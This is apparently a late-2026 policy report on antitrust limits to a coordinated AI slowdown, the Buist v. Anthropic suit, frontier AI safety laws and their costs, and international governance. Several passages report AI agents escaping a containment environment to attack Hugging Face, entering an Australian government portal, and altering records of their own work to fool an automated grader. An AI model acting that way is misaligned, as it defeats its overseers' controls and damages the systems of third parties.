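| Common test standard | "We will all use the same outside test of hacking ability, and each company will decide what to do with its result." | Moderate |
| Joint cap on training compute | "None of us will train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations before July 2027." | High |

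When companies decide separately, each writes its own policy and can change it without asking anyone. The antitrust risk rises if a company adds "provided that our competitors do the same", because that sounds like an offer. The FTC can pursue such offers even when nobody accepts them. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, after Valassis used an investor call to signal how its rival could help end a price war. Developers should therefore record their own reasons for slowing down and avoid exchanging policy drafts.

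Sharing a warning about a new attack helps every developer protect its customers and doesn't limit what anyone sells. Warnings about a company's own unreleased model are more difficult, because they can reveal what it will sell next and when. An outside body could receive these warnings and remove the sender's name and any commercial details before passing them on. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts the exchange of certain cyber threat information from antitrust law. The Act was originally set to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only temporarily, so developers should check that it is in force before relying on it.

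An agreement on a common test standard would probably survive an antitrust challenge if the standard is open to every developer, rests on evidence and leaves each company free to act on its own result. Companies can also use standards to exclude competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who would vote against plastic pipes. The US Supreme Court allowed the antitrust case against them to go ahead in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) protects organisations that develop standards, but that protection doesn't extend to AI developers that take part in them.

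**A joint cap on training compute** is the only draft that stops all three companies from racing, and it is the most likely to be illegal. The companies could argue that the cap limits what goes into a model rather than how many customers they serve, and that it lasts only a few months. But the purpose of the cap is to delay better products, and their signatures prove that they agreed to it. If 20 million subscribers sued and a court found that the delay had cost each of them $1 a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million in damages.

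A developer with Anthropic's sales could pay that sum with less than two weeks' revenue, so damages alone may not deter it. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges for the clearest violations, and a convicted executive can go to prison for up to ten years. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials don't object to the agreement.

The companies might try to reduce the risk by avoiding direct contact with each other. In their 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing, which Felstead analyses, Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, the auditor would tell the others, and all of them would pause work on similar models. An objective test and an independent auditor would strengthen the companies' defence, but the arrangement would still be suspect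 as an output limit, because one company's failure would stop the others from developing their products.

A law that required the cap would largely solve the problem, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Informal encouragement from officials protects companies much less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their joint programme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court answered that even tacit approval by officials would not have made it legal. The White House has told AI developers to agree on standards among themselves, but that does not give them immunity from competition law.

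### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei requested an exemption that would cover only "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. By October some companies seem to have wanted more. Koenig (2026) writes in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

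OpenAI said in September that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. The talks had been going on for several weeks and appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. OpenAI's position is compatible with Amodei's because companies can usually share warnings without an exemption, but would probably need one to agree on a limit to the pace of AI development.

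Ferguson, the FTC's chair, distrusts requests for an exemption but may be more open to written guidance. He voted against the December 2024 withdrawal of guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department had issued in 2000 to explain which collaborations between competitors they would accept, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). Those guidelines would have helped frontier developers very little, though. Their "safety zones" covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less, or research ventures that had at least three independent competitors. If most frontier developers joined one agreement, there might not be three left outside it.

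Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thinks existing law is sufficient, and he invited developers to bring him specific concerns. The legal publisher Mondaq reports that the department was considering new guidance. Two former officials also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, argued that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work, and Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said existing laws already deal with dangerous products.

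Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the two agencies explained that companies could usually share technical information about threats, such as the signature of a malicious program, without harming competition. The same reasoning applies well to warnings about attacks on AI models. But the statement covers only information sharing and gives no reason to think that companies may agree on how fast to develop a product.

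Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they begin. They describe the proposed agreement, and the department replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't say. A judge may find the reasoning in a favourable letter persuasive, but the letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and a later administration could reverse the department's position.

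A bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would legally protect some exchanges of information. It covers exchanges about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from American models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. In September Bloomberg reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that lawmakers had added the text to the annual defence bill. The exemption would mostly reduce the legal risk of exchanges that are already lawful. Nothing reported about it suggests it would let developers agree to limit training.

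Lawmakers and smaller technology firms share Ferguson's worry that an exemption would protect the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. He points to California's frontier AI law, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

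In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One objected to letting the agencies trade any competition for safety, because the next request might involve some other social goal. The objection is reasonable, since competition officials have no special knowledge of how dangerous an AI model is. A legislature that wants a slower pace would do better to set a limit itself than to let companies choose one and have antitrust officials judge it.

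### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four AI subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in Northern California. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable.

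The plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow for safety, but they object to the companies deciding this together. Their lawyer wants the public to have better protection than "private self-serving agreements". The engineers lost to a very similar argument in 1978.

The evidence of an agreement is less convincing. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei proposed coordination, and the leaders of the other three companies endorsed his essay the same day. A court could read that as an offer and three acceptances, or as four executives with similar opinions who hadn't agreed on a date, limit or penalty. Altman's remark that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption referred to giving people confidence in AI safety, not to slowing development, though it sounds damaging out of context.

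The plaintiffs also say the coordination began with the July letter, but its signatories were employees, who can't normally commit their companies to an agreement. To win damages, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the alleged agreement made their subscriptions worse. That will be hard because OpenAI's pauses followed problems with its own agents. Anthropic's delay in November could become new evidence for them, so the company needs records showing that it made the decision alone.

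Some of these matters may have moved since the latest firm reports.

| Matter | Position | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on competitor collaboration | Withdrawn, with the agencies asking the public about a replacement | June 2026 |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Part of the annual defence bill, according to one source | September 2026 |
| Justice Department guidance on AI safety | Under consideration | September 2026 |
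| *Buist v. Anthropic* | No class certified, according to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* | 3 October 2026 |

Even if the Banks–Schiff bill, new guidance and *Buist* had all gone the companies' way, developers would not have had a secure right to slow down together by December 2026. The bill protects the exchange of information, guidance wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and a victory in *Buist* would settle only the legality of what the companies had done so far.

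### The position in EU law

An American exemption wouldn't protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it can apply to companies based elsewhere if the agreement's effects reach the EU. Its list of examples includes agreements that limit "technical development", wording that fits a joint cap on training compute even more closely than the Sherman Act's does. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

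In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the agreement. The carmakers were limiting a technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be limiting one they consider dangerous. Still, the case shows that the Commission can treat an agreement about the pace of technical progress as a cartel, even when it doesn't fix prices.

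EU law leaves more room for public benefits than the American *per se* rule. Article 101(3) allows an agreement that improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. Developers would have to prove all of this. They might struggle to convince the Commission that slowing development counts as progress, and that companies acting separately or a law couldn't achieve the same result.

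An EU regulation on research agreements, in force since 2023, automatically exempts some joint projects from the ban on anticompetitive agreements. For competitors, it generally applies only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and it excludes most agreements to limit output. Joint safety research could therefore qualify if the partners' combined share were small enough, but an agreement to slow down AI development in general could not.

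The four drafts would therefore probably rank in the same order in Europe as in the United States. Developers with an unusual plan can ask the Commission for informal guidance, but this guidance doesn't bind courts. They would be safest if EU law required the slower pace and left them no choice, because Article 101 applies only to what companies decide for themselves.

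## Making safety duties binding while limiting the cost to innovation

A law can make every frontier developer take the same precautions without any agreement between rivals, so it avoids the antitrust problem. It also binds companies that won't volunteer. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for the state's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). It found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks normal practice, but that some reported too little to protect the public.

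Binding rules require even careful developers to spend time proving that they are careful. A legislature can limit this burden through the kind of duty it creates, the companies it covers and the dates it sets.

### Disclosure or prior approval

A disclosure law lets a company release any model as long as it publishes certain facts. SB 53 is mostly a law of this kind. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. If it makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from models that its own staff use. Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers to the attorney general, and the company may not punish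 them for it.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, which gives developers a reason to promise less. California can seek a penalty from a company that promised 200 hours of testing and did 150, but it would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing.

Under prior approval, a regulator has to agree before a company can release a model. This can stop a dangerous release, but safe models also have to wait. If approval took eight weeks and one model in 20 was dangerous, the regulator would delay 19 safe models by eight weeks each to stop the dangerous one. The delay would be worthwhile if that model could have caused a catastrophe, but not if it would have caused only minor damage.

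California's SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a large model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### Which companies to cover

Lawmakers mostly decide which companies a safety law covers by the computing power they use for training or by their revenue. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts, so they can tell whether a law will apply. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would take about 69 million hours to reach that threshold, which would cost roughly $140 million at a rent of $2 an hour. Reaching the EU's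 threshold of 10²⁵ would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions, which a start-up could easily afford. Both costs will fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller companies.

Revenue is a better guide than training compute to whether a company can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure well how dangerous a model is. California's SB 53 therefore uses both. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million need a safety framework. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that threshold, so a large company can't avoid the framework requirement by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

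The law's penalty clause covers only large developers, those above the $500 million threshold. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need to pass another law.

### Dates, sandboxes and safe harbours

Phasing in safety duties gives companies time to prepare and regulators time to hire. This approach is less suitable for frontier AI, where a model can be out of date within six months and several generations could be released during a two-year wait.

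A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The AI Act requires every EU country to offer at least one. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith doesn't face fines for breaking the Act during the test, though it still has to pay for any damage it causes to others. This works well for a hospital testing diagnostic software, but it is riskier for a frontier model, which might escape the test environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an environment that OpenAI built to contain them.

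Safe harbours can also prevent duplicated work. Under SB 53, a developer can meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule if the state has found that rule at least as strict. New York has a similar option, but a developer that uses it must send the same reports to the state at the same time, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. This adds little work for the company, and New York doesn't have to wait for a federal agency to pass on a warning.

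### The main laws compared

The table includes the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, because the 2026 Omnibus delayed them. The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. The last row describes a bill in the US Congress, as introduced.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026, and August 2027 for models released before the duties began | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, protect the weights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
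| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027 or August 2028, after the Omnibus delay | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The same for most breaches, but the lower of the two amounts for small firms |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report on each model, protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury | $1 million per violation |
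| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, report on each model, send quarterly summaries of internal risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Not passed | Framework, yearly audit, continuous checks on the largest developers | Reports go to a new federal office | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaching an emergency order |

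New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the original penalties of $10 million and $30 million and replaced the computing-power threshold for large developers with California's $500 million revenue threshold. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline. It also authorized a new office in its Department of Financial Services to write detailed rules, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the state can update some details without passing another law. Accredited universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

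### What counts as an incident

A short reporting deadline is of little use if the law defines incidents too narrowly. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model or a theft of model weights only if the incident causes death or bodily injury. A California State Assembly analysis lists this narrowing among the changes to the bill.

The break-in at Hugging Face hurt no one, so it wouldn't count as a loss of control under SB 53. It also fell far short of the law's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might still have had to report it under the law's rule on deception. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The American Conservative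 reports that the agents altered records of their own work to trick the automated grader, but lawyers could dispute whether that counts as getting around the company's controls.

Reporting deadlines also start too late to help if a developer isn't monitoring its models. SB 53's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer knows or reasonably believes that one has happened. For the July break-in, both periods would have started only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A law could fix this by requiring developers to monitor their agents and review the logs within a set time.

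### Britain and China

Britain has no law specifically on frontier models. Since 2023 it has asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, to apply common principles to AI in their fields. The government elected in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by September 2026. The lack of a law keeps costs low and lets the UK AI Security Institute change its tests quickly, but testing remains voluntary.

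Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment calls for at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse to answer, and a refusal rate of at least 95%. Many of the questions concern political content, so passing is not good evidence that a model cannot be misused for cyberattacks. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. China's developers stayed close behind the American leaders under this system, which suggests that prior approval need not stop an industry from growing, though they might have moved faster without it.

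### Would the fines deter anyone?

The EU can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a maximum fine would take a larger share of a smaller company's turnover.

Suppose that releasing a model five weeks early, without the required tests, adds a tenth to a company's sales during those weeks.

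| | €20 billion company | €100 million company |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | €600 million | €3 million |
| Maximum fine | €600 million | €15 million |
| Maximum fine as a share of turnover | 3% | 15% |
| Gain from releasing early | €192 million | About €1 million |
| Chance of the maximum fine that would cancel the gain | 32% | 6% |

The large company would come out ahead if its chance of paying the maximum fine were below 32%, while the small company's chance would have to be below about 6%.

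Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of two amounts, which would be €3 million for a company with a turnover of €100 million. But fines for general-purpose models come under Article 101, which has no such clause. A company with that turnover would often be too large for the lower cap anyway, since the EU's usual limit is fewer than 250 employees and either €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. The European Commission must still keep every fine proportionate, so it probably wouldn't take 15% of a small developer's turnover for a minor breach.

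Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. The largest in the first seven years of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, was €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, about 1% of the company's annual revenue, when the cap was 4%. If the Commission fined the €20 billion developer a quarter of the AI Act's maximum, the developer would pay €150 million, less than it would gain by releasing early. Early release would therefore be profitable even if the developer was certain to be caught.

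The European Commission's power to restrict a model may be a better deterrent. If the large company makes a quarter of its sales in the EU, losing those sales for two weeks would cancel its gain.

California's penalties are far too small to deter a company of this size by themselves. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so a developer that gained $192 million would have to pay it 192 times to cancel out the gain. SB 53 relies more on embarrassment, since a company has to publish its promises and can't lie about whether it kept them.

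Daily penalties are better at deterring delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, a five-week breach could cost a company $35 million. Ignoring an emergency order for the same period could cost it $350 million, and a wilful breach would be a crime.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered subjects ranging from workforce training to frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and would have stopped states from regulating some of the same matters for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

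Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the bill's three tiers. Each tier carries its own duties and those of any tier below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each model and report incidents |
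| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and have a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether its precautions are good enough |

The federal minimum requirements would fix SB 53's main weakness, which is that a developer can satisfy the law with a vague framework. The bill also covers loss of control and theft of model weights even if no one is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would be easier to classify as an incident.

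If an outside body found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then stop the developer from training, releasing or using the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. This process would hinder innovation less than requiring prior approval, because developers of safe models would not have to wait for permission.

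But the government would have to prove that the danger was imminent. GPT-6 Astra's ability to break into well-protected systems might not have been enough, because OpenAI had put safeguards in place before release. A law requiring prior approval would have required OpenAI to show that those safeguards worked.

Some of the bill's definitions are also weak. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could use that forecast to justify great danger, and the people in danger might not be the ones who benefit. Under the revenue test, a laboratory that spent $5 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if it were running a very dangerous model internally. The responsible official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the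 law if better methods made dangerous models possible with less computing power.

PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) adds that the outside bodies would be immune from lawsuits except over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might risk approving a frontier model, but this immunity would also protect organisations that approved one carelessly.

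### National or state rules

In its original form, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It targeted laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and set conditions for their own purchases.

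On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If a federal law required incident reports within seven days, the original clause would override both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one. Under floor preemption, New York could keep its shorter deadline, but the federal one would replace California's.

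Many cases would be less clear. A state might require reports within a day but cover fewer kinds of incident, and companies and state officials could disagree about whether its rule was more protective. The bill should name someone to settle such disputes, or companies will have to wait for a court to rule.

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard. He argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and could make some withdraw from a state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replies that states acted because Congress hadn't, and that they can try different methods. He agrees that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal matter, but criticises a three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption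 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Schruers's argument is stronger for consumer products than for frontier safety. Thousands of businesses might sell a chatbot in all 50 states, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on a few very large developers. New York also copied several of California's definitions, so a developer can probably satisfy most of both laws with one framework.

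The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, an executive order created a Justice Department team to challenge such laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which resembled SB 53. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

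In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). No court had settled the question by the end of November.

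The FTC is also investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. An inquiry doesn't mean anyone has broken the law. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include advertising a safeguard that doesn't exist. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such enforcement could make developers describe their precautions more honestly without leading them to strengthen those precautions.

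### The prospects for a federal law

The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build better AI.

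Losing Republican support could keep the FRONTIER Act from becoming law. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If the president vetoed the bill, they would need two thirds of both chambers to override the veto. The bill also expires with the current Congress in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

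Another Democratic plan, which Senator Maria Cantwell published in October, goes further. It would set federal standards and require independent audits before developers release the models it covers (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could now return as its chair.

### What regulation costs

The industry's most prominent figure comes from CCIA chief economist Trevor Wagener, who estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, so we can't use it to determine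 the cost of a frontier safety law.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act estimated that a company selling a high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000–7,000 on complying and another €3,000–7,500 on having it checked, a total of about 5–9% of the system's value. A company without a quality management system might also need to spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up. A large firm can spread that cost over many products, while a start-up might have only one.

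The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, used the Commission's supporting study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that the Center had applied a worst-case cost too widely. All these figures are forecasts made before the Act passed, and cover products such as hiring software rather than frontier models.

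Jia, Jin and Wagman's 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in European and American start-ups before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. The study covered only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

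*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of those that disappeared had few users, but the fall in new apps is more worrying because some of the apps that were never released might have become popular. The study mainly compares the market before and after the law, so other changes in the app business could explain part of the fall.

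The GDPR also seems to have helped large companies for a while. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Soon after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies, and the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share relative to smaller rivals. By the end of 2018, websites were using about as many outside companies as before the law.

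We can't simply apply these numbers to frontier AI laws, because the GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including shops and one-person app makers, while SB 53 covers a handful of developers. The studies are a better warning of what could happen if lawmakers extended frontier duties to every company that uses AI.

### When clear rules help

Companies also lose time when they don't know what a regulator wants. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to seek US approval for a new type of high-risk medical device waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer than later ones. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Approval was faster after the regulator published objective guidelines on what it would test. Small companies were less likely to go first, probably because they could least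 afford the wait.

British financial regulators opened a sandbox for new firms in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2020) that firms raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entering it, compared with similar firms that had not. The regulator chose the participants, so some might have attracted investors anyway. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing firms that entered early with firms that entered later.

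These studies of medical devices and finance suggest that a published test with a clear pass mark costs companies less than a general duty to be safe. Frontier AI laws are too new for comparable research. A precise test is also harder to write for a frontier model than for most medical devices, because regulators can't write one for an ability that nobody has seen yet.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, argues that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The investor David Sacks had compared Amodei's proposals to the American offices that issue driving licences, which are notorious for their queues. Kahn cites airlines, since passengers might fly less if they didn't trust the inspectors. In American nuclear power, however, construction costs rose steeply in the 1970s, partly because safety rules changed while companies were still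 building the plants.

### Whether large developers want rules that exclude rivals

Critics on both the right and the left suspect that Anthropic supports regulation because the company would benefit. The American Conservative argues that only rich, established companies could meet strict rules, and that open models may be the real target. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) claims that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". On the left, The New Republic scorns a proposal Amodei published while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, under which the government could block models it considers too risky.

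Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets a regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. The American Conservative gives the example of railway companies that campaigned for published prices. Publishing prices made it harder for any one railway to offer secret discounts, even though open prices sound good for customers.

The usual answer to concerns about small firms is that the laws exempt them, and the American texts largely do. Suppose a large developer's duties cost $5 million a year. That would be 25% of revenue for a company with $20 million in annual sales, 1% at $500 million and 0.025% at $20 billion. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their heaviest duties only from $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups avoid the worst of the burden. SB 53 doesn't cover a company that adapts someone else's open model unless the company itself uses more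 than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company wouldn't need a yearly audit until it had spent $1 billion on AI, and a $1 million audit would add 0.1% to that.

The EU's rules protect small developers less than California's do. They apply above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute, whatever the developer's revenue, and the maximum fine is at least €15 million, which weighs most heavily on small companies. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose large-scale risks, but it needs lawyers and evidence. The charge that the rules favour large companies is therefore more plausible for Europe than for California, even though Meta, one of the largest, objected to the EU's code.

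New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, and California reduced its own from $10 million and narrowed its definition of an incident. These amendments mostly eased the burden on the largest companies, so they also don't fit the theory that large developers got strict rules to keep others out. Still, a law that reassures the public but requires little that the leading developers weren't already doing could be another form of regulatory capture. The texts don't show who asked for the changes.

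Developers of open models can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a duty to withdraw dangerous models would affect them more than developers of closed models. Losing open models would also harm safety. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM, to analyse the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models interfered with the work.

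Prior approval would give large companies the biggest advantage. A company with several models on the market can keep earning while it waits for a decision, but a newcomer with one model may run out of money. A legislature that chose prior approval could reduce this advantage by publishing the tests in advance, charging fees in proportion to revenue and giving the regulator a deadline.

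## What international bodies can add to national rules

A government can make its own developers wait for approval, but not developers abroad. According to *International Governance*, by the French safety group CeSIA, the basic reason national rules fall short is that no single country has a monopoly on AI development. Harm also crosses borders, as when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal.

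### Five jobs that cross borders

| Job | Why one country can't do it alone | Who attempts it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Governments may distrust research that a rival paid for | International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel |
| Comparable tests | Two institutes can test the same model in different ways and disagree | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
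| Common reporting | Companies that answer different questions in each country are hard to compare | The OECD, for the G7 |
| Incident alerts | The victim and the developer may be in different countries | Signatories of the Paris Call, the US–China channel |
| Assurance that a rival country is also holding back | A government can't inspect data centres abroad without permission | Nobody yet |

Countries can do the first three jobs without revealing much that matters to their security. The last job is much harder, because a government would have to let foreigners look at some of its most valuable technology. It is also the most important one for a slowdown, because countries, like companies, need to notice quickly if a rival cheats.

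### What the existing bodies do

None of the bodies below can give an order to a developer.

| Body | Members | Output | Latest activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries and several international organisations | A review of the research, with shorter updates | Second edition, February 2026 |
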